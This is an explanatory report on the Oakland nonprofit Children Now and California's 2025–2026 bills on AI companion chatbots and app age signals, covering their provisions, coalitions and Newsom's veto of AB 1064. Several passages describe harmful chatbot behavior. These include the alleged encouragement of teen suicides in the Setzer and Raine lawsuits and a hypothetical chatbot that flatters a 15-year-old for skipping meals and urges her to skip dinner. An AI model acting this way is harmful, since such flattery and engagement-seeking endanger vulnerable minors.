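# Children Now and California's laws on AI companion chatbots and children's online safety

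## What is Children Now, and how does it try to change California law?

Children Now is a nonprofit research and advocacy organization in Oakland, California. It tries to change state law and the state budget in favor of children and young people, from before birth to age 26, and its subjects run from health insurance and preschool to school funding and foster care. Online safety is a small part of this work. In 2025 Children Now sponsored AB 1043, a bill on how devices and app stores tell apps a user's age range. The same year California legislators took up SB 243 and AB 1064, two bills on companion chatbots. (AB stands for Assembly Bill and SB for Senate Bill.)

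A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. Each California bill defines the term in its own words, so one bill may cover a product that another does not.

### Founding, leadership and money

James Steyer, a civil rights lawyer, founded Children Now in 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steyer, James P(earson)*, which describes it as a national advocacy and media organization. Children Now today focuses on California. Steyer later founded Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and media, which says he led Children Now as CEO in the 1980s and 1990s. Common Sense Media now campaigns for chatbot legislation in Sacramento, but the two organizations are separate, and one group's position is not evidence of the other's.

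Ted Lempert, a Democrat from the San Francisco Peninsula, is the president of Children Now. He served in the State Assembly, the lower house, from 1988 to 1992 and again from 1996 until term limits ended his service in 2000. In between, he was a San Mateo County supervisor. His official biography, Children Now's *Ted Lempert*, credits him with more than 75 bills signed by three governors. His district was in Silicon Valley, and the American Electronics Association, an industry group, named him "High-Tech Legislator of the Year" five times. After leaving the Assembly, he co-founded EdVoice, an education reform organization, and ran it until 2003. The Org's *Ted Lempert*, a directory entry, dates his presidency of Children Now from September 2004. A press release that Children Now (2026) issued on June 30 quotes him as president.

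Contributions made up 92% of Children Now's $9.9 million in revenue in 2024, according to tax filings on ProPublica's page *Children Now*. The organization spent $8.1 million that year, nearly two thirds of it on pay for executives and staff. Its income is uneven, and in 2023 it took in only $5.3 million and ran a deficit of $2.5 million.

Foundations supply much of Children Now's money. Grantable's *Children Now*, a profile drawn from tax filings, counts $27.8 million in grants from 71 grantmakers between 2020 and 2025. The largest donors were the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation ($3.4 million), the David and Lucile Packard Foundation ($2.9 million) and the California Endowment ($1.7 million). Some of these foundations were built on technology fortunes. Packard's came from Hewlett-Packard, and the Gates Foundation, whose money came from Microsoft, gave about $950,000. Sunlight Giving, the family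 foundation of WhatsApp co-founder Brian Acton, also supports the research. The Hewlett Foundation's *Children Now* records an older example, a $1 million grant for education reform work in 2008.

Children Now thanks 16 funders in *The 2026 California Children's Report Card* (2026), and none is a technology company. The list covers foundations that support its research, so it does not rule out other kinds of corporate gifts. Critics have focused more on the organization's politics than on its donors. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, calls Children Now left-of-center and says it supports higher state spending on education, health care and welfare.

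### Sponsored bills, joint letters and a report card

Children Now models itself on successful interest groups. Its Charity Navigator profile, which it manages itself, lists their common strategies as "umbrella coverage, deep inside expertise and outside pressure". Sponsoring bills is part of the inside work. In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it and carries it through the legislature, while its sponsor is an outside organization that proposes the bill or works with the author to pass it. A sponsor often helps draft the text, finds witnesses and collects letters of support, so sponsorship is a much bigger commitment than adding a name to a list of supporters.

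Children Now's *Powering Policy Change* lists twelve bills for 2026, four that the group sponsored alone and eight that it sponsored with partners. One would set up a disaster fund for foster youth. Others would create teacher apprenticeships, require diaper manufacturers to disclose ingredients, and require infant formula makers to test for toxic elements. Two bills, both listed under "Health", concern technology. One would update the state's design code for online services that children are likely to use, and the other would suspend sales of AI-enabled toys for four years.

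Children Now applies outside pressure through The Children's Movement of California, a network it coordinates. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Children Now* describes the members as service providers, parent and student groups, businesses, and civic and faith-based organizations. When an issue comes up, Children Now circulates a letter and members decide whether to sign. Signers of a letter from Children Now (2020) included the California State PTA, the California School Nurses Organization, the California Breastfeeding Coalition and a summer camp.

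The network passed 6,000 organizations in 2025, according to Children Now's year-end review, *2025* (2025). Far fewer members sign each letter, so the network's size is a poor measure of support for any one bill. More than 380 organizations, about one member in sixteen, backed AB 1043, and more than 460 opposed a cut to a support line for foster families. The largest recent count in Children Now's list of press releases is the 950 or more organizations, about one member in six, that called for a reform of education governance in May 2026.

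Children Now tries to persuade lawmakers more gradually through the California Children's Report Card, which it publishes every other year. The 2026 edition grades the state on 30 issues. The grades measure what the state does, not how children are faring in general. Henry, Brown and Bowers, in California Black Media, quoted an earlier edition's explanation that each grade reflects progress in passing and carrying out policies and in paying for services. Camp writes in *California's most important report card* (2026) that the report is 100 pages long and that legislative staff often find it sobering. Children Now released the 2026 edition in January, hoping to influence legislators in that spring's budget talks, according to California News Service's *California scores poorly on many issues in 2026 Children's Report Card* (2026). The state got a C-minus or worse on nearly half the issues.

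The Report Card also covers online safety. EdSource (2026) reported its findings that about one in three young people say cyberbullying has affected them and that 40% of high school students know of AI deepfakes being shared at school. Many of these deepfakes, which are fabricated images, videos or recordings of people, were sexual. Kelly Hardy, who co-wrote the Report Card, named AB 1043 as a sign of progress. This new law, which was Children Now's own bill, makes operating systems and app stores deal with users' ages.

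EdSource, California News Service and the California School Boards Association (CSBA) do not report the grade for online safety, although CSBA's *2026 children's report card finds California earns a C average in education* (2026) gives the grades for all eight health categories, including a C-minus for supporting mental health. None of the three mentions a recommendation on AI or companion chatbots. The AI harm EdSource highlights is students making deepfakes of one another at school, which is a different problem from a child's attachment to a chatbot.

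Children Now shared the results through its network. In *Children Now Releases 2026 California Children's Report Card, Webinar on Jan. 21*, Garrett, McCarthy and Bradley (2026) invited county officials to a Children's Movement briefing whose program included online safety.

### From youth mental health to technology

Children Now took up technology as a health problem. In its review of 2025, it reported the signing of AB 1043 under a heading about children's mental health. It argued there that mental health problems have become the leading reason for hospitalizing children in California, that the state ranks last for parents' ability to get their children mental health care, and that age-inappropriate experiences online worsen the problem.

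Children Now makes its case at greater length in *Social Media, Social Gaming, & Youth Mental Health*, a policy report from April 2025. The report sorts the possible harms of social media by three mechanisms: the time young people spend on it, the content they see, and the way they interact, for instance by posting and talking or by silently scrolling. On time, it cites research in which young people who used social media for more than three hours a day were twice as likely to report symptoms of depression and anxiety. This link does not show whether social media use causes the symptoms or the symptoms lead to more use. In another study the report cites, anxiety and depression rose among American college students after Facebook arrived on their campuses. Because the site reached campuses at different times, that study offers stronger evidence of cause and effect.

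The report also cites evidence of social media's benefits. In one survey, 67% of adolescents said social media made them feel supported in difficult times, and the report says experts still dispute whether its net effect is good or bad. The report found less research on games with chat and messaging, which it calls social gaming, and almost no regulation of them. It doesn't mention AI chatbots in its discussion of harms or its recommendations.

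Much of the report is about what courts will allow. By its account, federal courts had blocked three California laws on free speech grounds: one against addictive feeds for minors, one requiring protective default settings, and one requiring platforms to publish their moderation policies. Children Now therefore looked for measures that might survive, and made four recommendations:

- a working group to report to the legislature, as a cheaper substitute for a commission that had failed over its cost;
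- lessons for students and parents on using social media and games safely;
- age verification at the level of the device;
- warning labels that appear more and more often once a young user passes a daily time limit.

The third is the idea behind AB 1043. In the report's version, the manufacturer verifies the user's age when someone activates a phone or tablet, or through a later operating system update. The device then passes the age to app stores, apps and websites that need it. Children Now argued that this avoids Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, because the shield does not cover hardware companies. But the courts had stopped the three California laws under the First Amendment, and moving the duty from platforms to device makers does not remove that objection. Children Now partly concedes this when it asks for a narrowly drawn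 requirement that avoids problems of privacy, security and compelled speech. It looked to Utah, where a law on content filters for minors' devices had just taken effect, to see whether device rules could work and hold up in court.

Between April and June 2025, Children Now ran an online survey of 750 Californians aged 14 to 25 for Blue Shield of California, a health insurer with a youth mental health program. Children Now's *2025 BlueSky Youth Mental Health Survey* (2025) calls the results "both concerning and hopeful". The partnership does not seem to have stopped Children Now from challenging insurers, since one of its 2026 bills would let the state fine health plans that wrongly deny care.

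The main finding was that 94% of respondents had regular mental health challenges, up from 87% in 2023. The Report Card included the figure, and CalMatters' *These teens have the weight of the world on their shoulders* (2026) repeated it as a fact about the state's youth. The figure is an estimate from an online poll, and it counts anyone who reports a concern in an average month, most often stress or anxiety. The share who rated their own mental health as fair or poor, one third, is probably a better measure of serious trouble.

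LAist's *More young people in California struggle with anxiety, stress and social media* reported mixed answers about social media. More than half of the respondents spent over four hours a day on it. More than 40% said it was good for their mental health, while nearly a third said it was harmful. About one in three had been cyberbullied, and about seven in ten said social media contributed to a negative body image. Respondents also worried about the cost of housing (87%) and gun violence (85%), so life online was one source of strain among several. Lishaun Francis, who directs Children Now's work on behavioral health, said "Companies are preying on our young people for profit," a stronger claim than the numbers alone would support.

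### How a bill becomes law, and where a position is on record

A member of the Assembly or the Senate introduces a bill, and a policy committee then holds a hearing and votes on it. SB 1119, a 2026 bill on children and companion chatbots, had a policy committee hearing on April 20, and staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee wrote *Companion chatbots* (2026) for it. A bill that would cost the state money goes next to the Appropriations Committee, where the proposed social media commission that Children Now wrote about stalled. If the full house passes the bill, it goes through the same steps in the other house. Another chatbot bill had reached this halfway point when Common Sense Media published its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026). If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor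 can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

Organizations can take part at each of these stages, and they leave different traces.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill analysis, which legislative staff write before a hearing or floor vote | Who sponsors the bill, and which organizations have registered support or opposition by name | How hard an organization worked, and whether it changed its mind after later amendments |
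| Letter to a committee or the governor | The reasons for a position, any changes the writer wants and, on a joint letter, every signatory | Whether the letter changed anyone's vote |
| Testimony at a hearing | Who spoke, for which organization, and in what terms | The views of groups that only wrote or stayed away |
| Quarterly lobbying report to the state | Which bills an organization's lobbyists worked on in those three months, and its total lobbying costs | Which side it took, and what it spent on any one bill |

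In an analysis of SB 1119 for an Assembly committee, staff of the California Legislature (2026) wrote that "children's advocacy groups and technology reform organizations" supported the bill. Children Now would fit that description, but only the list of names below that summary can show whether it was one of them. The staff also called the bill "author-sponsored", meaning it had no outside sponsor.

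An organization missing from a committee's list of supporters may have taken no position, but it may also have sent its letter too late for the staff to count it, or worked through a coalition that signed under another name. Even a sponsor's biggest effort can come too late to be listed. The Children's Movement sent its letter with more than 380 signatories to Governor Gavin Newsom on September 23, 2025, after the legislature had finished its work for the year and too late for any committee's list.

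## Did Children Now support the companion chatbot bills of 2025?

Children Now is not among the registered supporters or opponents of SB 243 or AB 1064 in seven lists that legislative staff compiled between April and September 2025. Both bills reached Governor Newsom that September. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

Four of the lists are in analyses of SB 243, all titled *Companion chatbots* (2025), by staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Assembly Judiciary Committee and the Senate Rules Committee. Three are in analyses of AB 1064, which share the bill's title, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), and come from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Senate Rules Committee.

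| Date of list (2025) | Bill | Staff who compiled it | Organizations in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | SB 243 | Senate Judiciary | 4 |
| April 22 | AB 1064 | Assembly Privacy | 4 |
| July 8 | SB 243 | Assembly Privacy | 5 |
| July 15 | SB 243 | Assembly Judiciary | 8 |
| July 15 | AB 1064 | Senate Judiciary | 6 |
| September 8 | AB 1064 | Senate Rules | 23 |
| September 10 | SB 243 | Senate Rules | 3 |

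Common Sense Media was on SB 243's list in April, missing on July 8 and back a week later. A late letter could explain a gap like that, but it is less likely to explain why a name is missing from all seven lists.

This finding covers only these seven lists. An organization's support could appear only in another analysis, such as the Senate Health Committee's analysis of SB 243 or the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1064. Hearing testimony and Children Now's lobbying reports could also show work that the lists don't include.

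There is a larger gap in the evidence on the late campaign for AB 1064. Nearly 70 organizations were urging Newsom to sign the bill by September 22, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). The release names only a handful of them, including the California Catholic Conference and the state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. Children Now is not one of those named, but it could be among the dozens of others.

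Children Now's own requests to the governor are better evidence of its position. On September 25, Children Now (2025) asked members of The Children's Movement to contact Newsom about nine bills, on subjects such as hearing aids, home visits to young families and disaster aid for foster youth. The list included AB 1043, its bill on age signals, but not SB 243 or AB 1064, although both were awaiting Newsom's decision by then. Children Now also named nine bills from its earlier newsletters that had failed, none of which concerned chatbots.

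The chatbot bills were therefore probably not a priority for Children Now that year. It may still have supported them, since an organization can send a letter supporting a bill without asking its whole network to call the governor. CalMatters' database of legislative positions lists its support for two later chatbot bills, SB 1119 and SB 867.

### SB 243: warnings, a suicide protocol and a right to sue

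Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced SB 243 in January 2025. He cited the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, from Padilla's office.

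SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over many interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT even if its developer does not sell it as a companion. The final version of the bill exempts certain products.

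Companies that offer companion chatbots in California must:

- maintain and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
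- take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027.

The law also includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue a company themselves. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

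Earlier versions went further. In July the bill still required companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Assembly Privacy staff gave the example of a chatbot that messages an inactive user "I miss you". The July version would also have required regular audits by independent third parties, and companies would have had to notify every user, at the start of each interaction and every three hours after that, that the chatbot was not human.

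The September 4 amendments removed the audits and the rules on rewards and engagement, limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors, and delayed the law's effective date. But they also strengthened the bill by adding the protections against sexual content.

Support shifted as the text changed. By July 15, the Assembly Judiciary Committee listed eight supporters, including pediatricians, two psychiatric associations, Common Sense Media and Transparency Coalition.ai, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Six days after the September amendments, only the California State Association of Psychiatrists, the National AI Youth Council and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy were still listed as supporters.

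The timing suggests that some groups left because of the weaker text, but the lists don't include reasons. Transparency Coalition was no longer listed but still thanked Padilla when the bill passed. After the signing, its co-founder Jai Jaisimha called the law "an important first step" in a statement released by Padilla's office. While both bills were awaiting Newsom's decision, Common Sense Media argued that only AB 1064 would protect children from AI companions and still leave the industry room to innovate.

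The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1 on September 10, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 33 to 3 the next day. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

#### The case against SB 243

Four business groups opposed SB 243 to the end: the California Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association of California, and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They objected most to the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. They argued that general-purpose AI models are much less likely to make users think they are talking to a person, and that a phrase like "social needs" could cover a practice job interview.

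Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied that the bill was about emotional dependence as well as deception. They cited a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT, and argued that a practice interview would not normally amount to a core social relationship. Her case shows that people can become attached to a general-purpose chatbot, but not how common this is.

The business groups also warned that companies could be sued over trivial faults, such as a glitch that delayed a three-hour reminder. They wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer. Assembly Judiciary staff pointed out that a person can sue only after suffering an "injury in fact", a real and specific harm. A missed reminder would not be enough unless it led to harm, such as a worsening mental health condition. This answers the glitch example well, but companies could still face costly disputes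 over whether a chatbot had caused someone's illness.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposed the bill on free speech grounds. It argued that the rules on engagement and suicide content regulated speech based on its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly drawn. The foundation accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling purpose, but thought the required protocol was too vague.

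Assembly Judiciary staff took part of this concern seriously, seeing a possible parallel between SB 243's reports on suicidal conversations and the California law on moderation policies that federal courts had already blocked. They thought SB 243's reporting duty was narrower, and they expected the notices that a chatbot is not human to survive a court challenge because they are factual. The September amendments then removed the engagement rules, which the foundation had objected to first, but kept the protocol and the warning about minors, which it had also objected to.

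### AB 1064: a ban with conditions

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the Assembly, wrote AB 1064, which Common Sense Media sponsored. The bill began as a broad system for regulating AI that children use. In the April version, a nine-member standards board would have sorted products into four risk levels modeled on the European Union's AI Act. The prohibited level would have included companion chatbots that could foreseeably attempt therapy, cause a harmful emotional attachment or manipulate a child into harmful behavior. The bill also covered collecting children's biometric data, software that grades or disciplines pupils, and advertising aimed at children.

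Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that nine unelected people would write rules for a fast-moving industry. Staff of the Assembly Privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, replied that her bill itself settled the basic policy and gave the board enough direction. Bauer-Kahan dropped the board in May, which made the dispute irrelevant. Common Sense Media and Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, attributed the narrowing of the bill to the state's budget problems.

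The September 5 amendments narrowed the bill to companion chatbots. They removed limits on training AI with children's personal information, protections for whistleblowers, and rules on other AI products. They also added a new definition, based on a New York law, under which a system counted as a companion chatbot only if it remembered the user's earlier conversations and preferences, asked unprompted emotional questions, and kept up a dialogue about personal matters.

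Companies could not offer such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering the child therapy that no licensed or credentialed professional directly supervises, or steering the child away from professional help or a suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
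- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
- putting agreement with the user ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against these harms.

Until 2027, the ban would have applied only when a company actually knew that a user was a child. After that, a company would have had to treat users as children unless it had reasonably determined that they were not. The Attorney General, children who suffered actual harm, and their parents could have sued over violations.

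A hypothetical case shows how much stricter this was than SB 243. A 15-year-old gives her age when she signs up for a chatbot. The chatbot tells her that it is AI, reminds her every three hours to take a break, produces no sexual content and refers her to a crisis line if she mentions suicide. The company publishes its protocol, posts the warning about minors and files its annual reports, so it complies with SB 243.

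The chatbot also remembers her worries, asks unprompted how she feels about her body and talks with her for weeks about her friends. One evening she writes that she has skipped lunch all week and is proud of it. The chatbot tends to agree with its users, so it praises her discipline and suggests skipping dinner too.

SB 243 would cover that reply only if a court read "self-harm" broadly enough to include disordered eating. The company would have violated AB 1064 before the conversation began, by offering a child a chatbot that could foreseeably encourage disordered eating and prioritize agreeing with her over her safety.

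#### The coalitions and their arguments

The coalition for AB 1064 was larger and more varied than the one for SB 243. By September 8, it had 23 registered organizations, including pediatricians, child psychiatrists, the Children's Advocacy Institute, the youth-led AI policy group Encode, and groups working against suicide and human trafficking. Tech Oversight California also backed the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025). Attorney General Rob Bonta supported it later in September.

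Supporters argued that millions of children were already using an untested product. In Common Sense Media's research, nearly three quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions and more than half used them regularly. About a third of users reported negative experiences, such as discomfort with something a chatbot had done. The coalition also cited lawsuits over the deaths of Setzer and of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family alleges that ChatGPT gave him instructions for suicide. The allegations were unproven, but the bill's list covered the kind of behavior they described.

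CCIA led the opposition, joined by TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Civil Justice Association, CalBroadband and Chamber of Progress. In the spring they called fears about chatbots and teenage mental health a "moral panic" and cited a study in which elementary school students discussed books with a deliberately humanlike chatbot. The students valued the reading activity more than a control group did. The study tested a supervised reading tool built around a set of children's books, so it provides little evidence about open-ended companions that teenagers use alone.

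On September 19, CCIA (2025) and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill. They acknowledged that the amendments had improved it but still considered its definitions vague. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis that Assembly staff updated after the veto, contains their fullest argument against the final version. They argued that no company could guarantee that a general-purpose model would never encourage disordered eating, because ordinary weight-loss advice might do so when the model had no information about a user's illness. They also considered the rule against putting agreement ahead of accuracy unworkable, and asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa Claus, or a child who wanted to know whether a sick parent would die. They predicted that companies facing lawsuits would shut minors out, and that students would lose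 tutors and translation tools.

Assembly staff described the list of harms as closed and limited to the worst behavior. They also said the bill covered general-purpose chatbots that simulated a lasting relationship, such as the version of ChatGPT that Raine used. This partly confirms the industry's reading. But the definition required all three companion features, so a company could have avoided the ban by giving minors a less personal version that did not remember them or ask unprompted emotional questions.

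#### The veto

The Senate passed AB 1064 by 31 to 6, and the Assembly then approved the final version by 60 to 8. Assembly members Castillo, Dixon and Sanchez, who had voted against the broader version in June, voted for the final version.

Newsom vetoed Bauer-Kahan's bill in October. He called the harms "abhorrent" and said he strongly supported its goal, but he accepted the industry's central argument. He wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He thought teenagers needed to learn how AI works and how to judge its output, which they could not do if the law kept the tools from them. He pointed to SB 243 as the framework to build on and promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

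Before the veto, supporters had disputed the claim that the bill was a ban. Common Sense Media maintained that it restricted only companion chatbots without safeguards, and its founder, James Steyer, called the bill "pro-kid and pro-tech". The two sides disagreed about whether a company could build a companion chatbot that met the bill's test. "Not foreseeably capable" is a demanding standard for a system whose replies even its maker cannot fully predict, and the bill set no testing procedure for establishing compliance. Newsom's worry was therefore reasonable, although he did not address the option of giving minors a chatbot without the companion features.

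Both houses passed the bill by more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The legislature did not override the veto, which was struck from the Assembly's file on January 22, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1064*.

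## Which online safety bills did Children Now back?

Children Now sponsored AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, and in 2026 it supported AB 1856, which amended that law. It does not appear in the supporter lists checked for SB 976 and AB 1949, two online safety bills from 2024. Its position on the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 is unknown.

AB 1043 was the only online safety measure on the list of bills that Children Now (2025) published for its network in November 2025. The list did not include AB 56, a 2025 bill on warning labels for social media, although Children Now had recommended such labels in April.

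Buffy Wicks, a Democratic Assembly member from Oakland, wrote AB 1043 to address a weakness in California's privacy law. That law bars businesses from selling the personal information of children under 16 without consent, but only when a business actually knows the child's age, so a company can avoid the rule by not finding out. AB 1043 gives app developers that knowledge even if they don't want it.

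### How an age signal works

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) reproduces, takes effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1856 changed some details in September 2026, and CalMatters has the amended version. Suppose a father sets up a new phone for his 12-year-old daughter in 2027:

1. When he creates the account, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the phone's main user. He enters his daughter's birth date.
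2. The operating system places her in one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. She downloads a game and opens it. The developer must now request her age range from the operating system provider or the app store. If it asks the store, the store gets the range from the operating system and passes it on.
4. The developer receives the answer "under 13", but not her birth date.
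5. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing that she is under 13, even if it ignores the signal. It must use the age range to comply with other laws, and it may not share the signal for unrelated purposes.

If a developer has clear and convincing information of its own that a user's age differs from the age the phone provides, it must rely on that information instead. A streaming service might have such information if a parent has set up a child's profile.

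Operating system providers have until July 1, 2027 to offer the age question on devices that people set up before the law took effect. Developers have the same deadline to request signals for many apps already on those devices.

Violations can cost a company up to $2,500 per affected child if it was negligent and up to $7,500 if it acted intentionally. Only the Attorney General can sue, whereas SB 243, the companion chatbot law, lets injured people sue. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable for a wrong age signal. They are also not liable when someone other than the main user uses the device, such as when a child borrows a parent's tablet and its apps treat the child as an adult.

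### Does the law verify a child's age?

AB 1043 only requires the account holder to "indicate" a user's age, with no identity document, face scan or other check. But Children Now wrote in *Over 380 Organizations Demand Governor Newsom Protect Kids' Mental Health Online*, a press release of September 24, 2025, that device manufacturers would have to "verify" it.

Children Now had described the bill more accurately a day earlier, when it wrote to Governor Newsom that parents would "input" ages. Children Now's *380+ Pro-Kid Organizations Unite to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reprints the letter. But the organization still used "verify" in its December review of the year. The press release was also out of date about who had to act, because amendments of September 5 had replaced device manufacturers with operating system providers.

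The lack of verification was deliberate. California Assembly staff argued in *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) that a signal from the device would spare people from uploading identity documents to one app after another. Uploaded documents can leak. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a guide to the act by the law firm Kelley Drye, cites a breach at the chat service Discord that exposed 70,000 photo IDs.

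Legislative staff also expected the signal to be harder to cheat than a birth date box in each app, since a parent would enter the age once and the child could not change it later. But the text that Newsom signed has no provision preventing the child from changing it. The 2026 amendment bars companies from prompting users to change their age, but it does not stop a teenager who sets up a phone alone from claiming to be 18. The system will therefore work best for children whose parents set up their devices and answer truthfully.

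### The campaign for AB 1043

Children Now may not have been the bill's only sponsor at first. In June 2025, *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, listed Children Now and the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children as co-sponsors. Six weeks later, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025) listed only Children Now, as did the final Senate list in September. None of these documents explains the change.

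The Assembly passed a much broader version of the bill 76 to 0 on June 2. That version covered websites and other online services as well as apps, and it had six age ranges, beginning with children under 5. It would also have required app stores to get a parent's consent before anyone under 16 could download an app.

Senate Judiciary staff thought the consent rule was the part most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it limited access to lawful speech and made no exception for apps that help at-risk young people. Wicks agreed to remove it. She also removed websites from the bill to allow more time to work on technical problems, and later reduced the age ranges to the four that match the state's privacy law.

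The Assembly approved the final version 77 to 0 on September 13. Ten days later, more than 380 members of The Children's Movement, the network that Children Now coordinates, asked Newsom to sign it. The signatories included food banks, YMCAs, foster care agencies, LGBTQ centers and the SETI Institute. Few specialized in technology, so the letter is better evidence of broad support for the bill than of expert agreement on its design.

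The signatories argued that companies had deliberately ignored children's ages to avoid privacy laws, and that many relied on young users to report their own ages. AB 1043 still depends on self-reporting, but it moves that step to the device, where a parent normally enters the age.

Ted Lempert, Children Now's president, said online experiences were worsening a youth mental health crisis and that the bill "should serve as a national model". The letter cited federal data showing that more high school students feel persistently sad or consider suicide than a decade ago. Those figures do not show that apps caused the increase or that an age signal would reduce it. The law itself does not require apps to remove harmful content or change their design, so any mental health benefit will depend on the other laws that the signal triggers.

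Newsom signed AB 1043 on October 13, the same day as SB 243.

### Why technology companies supported it

Google, Meta and Internet Works publicly backed AB 1043 on September 9, in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Internet Works is a coalition whose members include Reddit, Pinterest and Roblox.

Meta said it wanted age checks centralized in app stores and operating systems. This would suit Meta, which runs social media apps, because other companies would have to collect the ages. Google's reasons for supporting the bill were less obvious, since it makes the Android operating system and runs an app store. It praised the bill for treating children's safety as "a shared responsibility across the ecosystem".

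The registered positions changed over the summer. Lenovo, a computer maker, was an opponent in July but a supporter by September 10, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Age verification signals* (2025). Removing device manufacturers from the bill probably helped, although the list does not include reasons. Pinterest, Internet Works and Common Sense Media had also joined the supporters by then. Chamber of Progress was still opposed, and TechNet had joined the opponents since July. Google and Meta were not on the list, so the evidence of their support is the press release. Apple, which makes the iPhone's operating system, appears in neither document.

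Lishaun Francis of Children Now welcomed the companies' support in the same release. The companies probably found AB 1043 easier to accept than AB 1064 because it gave them their users' ages but did not keep any product away from children.

### Objections on privacy and free speech

Chamber of Progress argued that parents are not always the best people to control what a child does online. An LGBTQ teenager with hostile parents may depend on anonymous communities or health apps, and the group feared that age signals and parental consent would expose such users. Wicks addressed much of this objection by dropping the consent rule. The Senate's September analysis still included the group's complaint about consent, although the bill no longer contained that rule.

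The group also warned that device makers and app stores would spend money on compliance they could have spent on better safety tools. That letter was about the May version, which placed more duties on these companies.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects to age signals in principle. In *A.B. 1856*, a July 2026 letter to a Senate committee, Alajaji (2026) wrote for the foundation that "No one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet." This objection still applies to the narrowed bill, because adults who set up their own phones must also state an age.

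Supporters answered the privacy concern by pointing to AB 1043's limits on data. Only the operating system provider needs the birth date, developers receive just an age range, and neither may share the signal with others for unrelated purposes. Senate Judiciary staff thought the bill was much safer on free speech grounds than earlier California laws because it did not require developers to restrict or moderate anything.

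That defense is strong if a court looks at AB 1043 alone. But developers must use the signal to comply with other laws, some of which restrict what minors can see or do, and a court that considers the laws together may be harder to persuade. No court had tested AB 1043 by mid-July 2026, according to Alajaji.

### The 2026 amendments

Newsom asked for changes when he signed the law. Streaming services and video game companies had told him it suited ordinary apps better than accounts a family shares across several devices. Wicks responded with AB 1856 in February 2026.

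Children Now also supported AB 1856. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026), Children Now and the group Elevate California applauded the bill's extension of the 2025 law. At that stage, the bill would have brought websites back under the law, with browsers passing on the age signal.

The Motion Picture Association thought the bill did too little for streaming services. It wanted family accounts to rely on their own age data and developers to be able to tell app stores to keep minors out. Committee staff objected that any company could then avoid the rules on children by excluding children. The bill made clear that reliable age information from a family account overrides the device's signal, rather than creating an exemption.

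EFF fought the extension to websites, and Wicks removed it on July 1. The final bill also exempts distributors of operating systems that anyone may copy, share and modify, addressing a concern of Linux developers. EFF then dropped its opposition to AB 1856 but still objected to the underlying law. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 69 to 0 in late August, CyberInsider (2026) reported, and it became law on September 10.

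### Would the signal reach a chatbot?

AB 1043 does not mention chatbots, but its definition of an application includes any chatbot app that a user downloads from an app store. Developers of such apps, like other developers, must request an age range.

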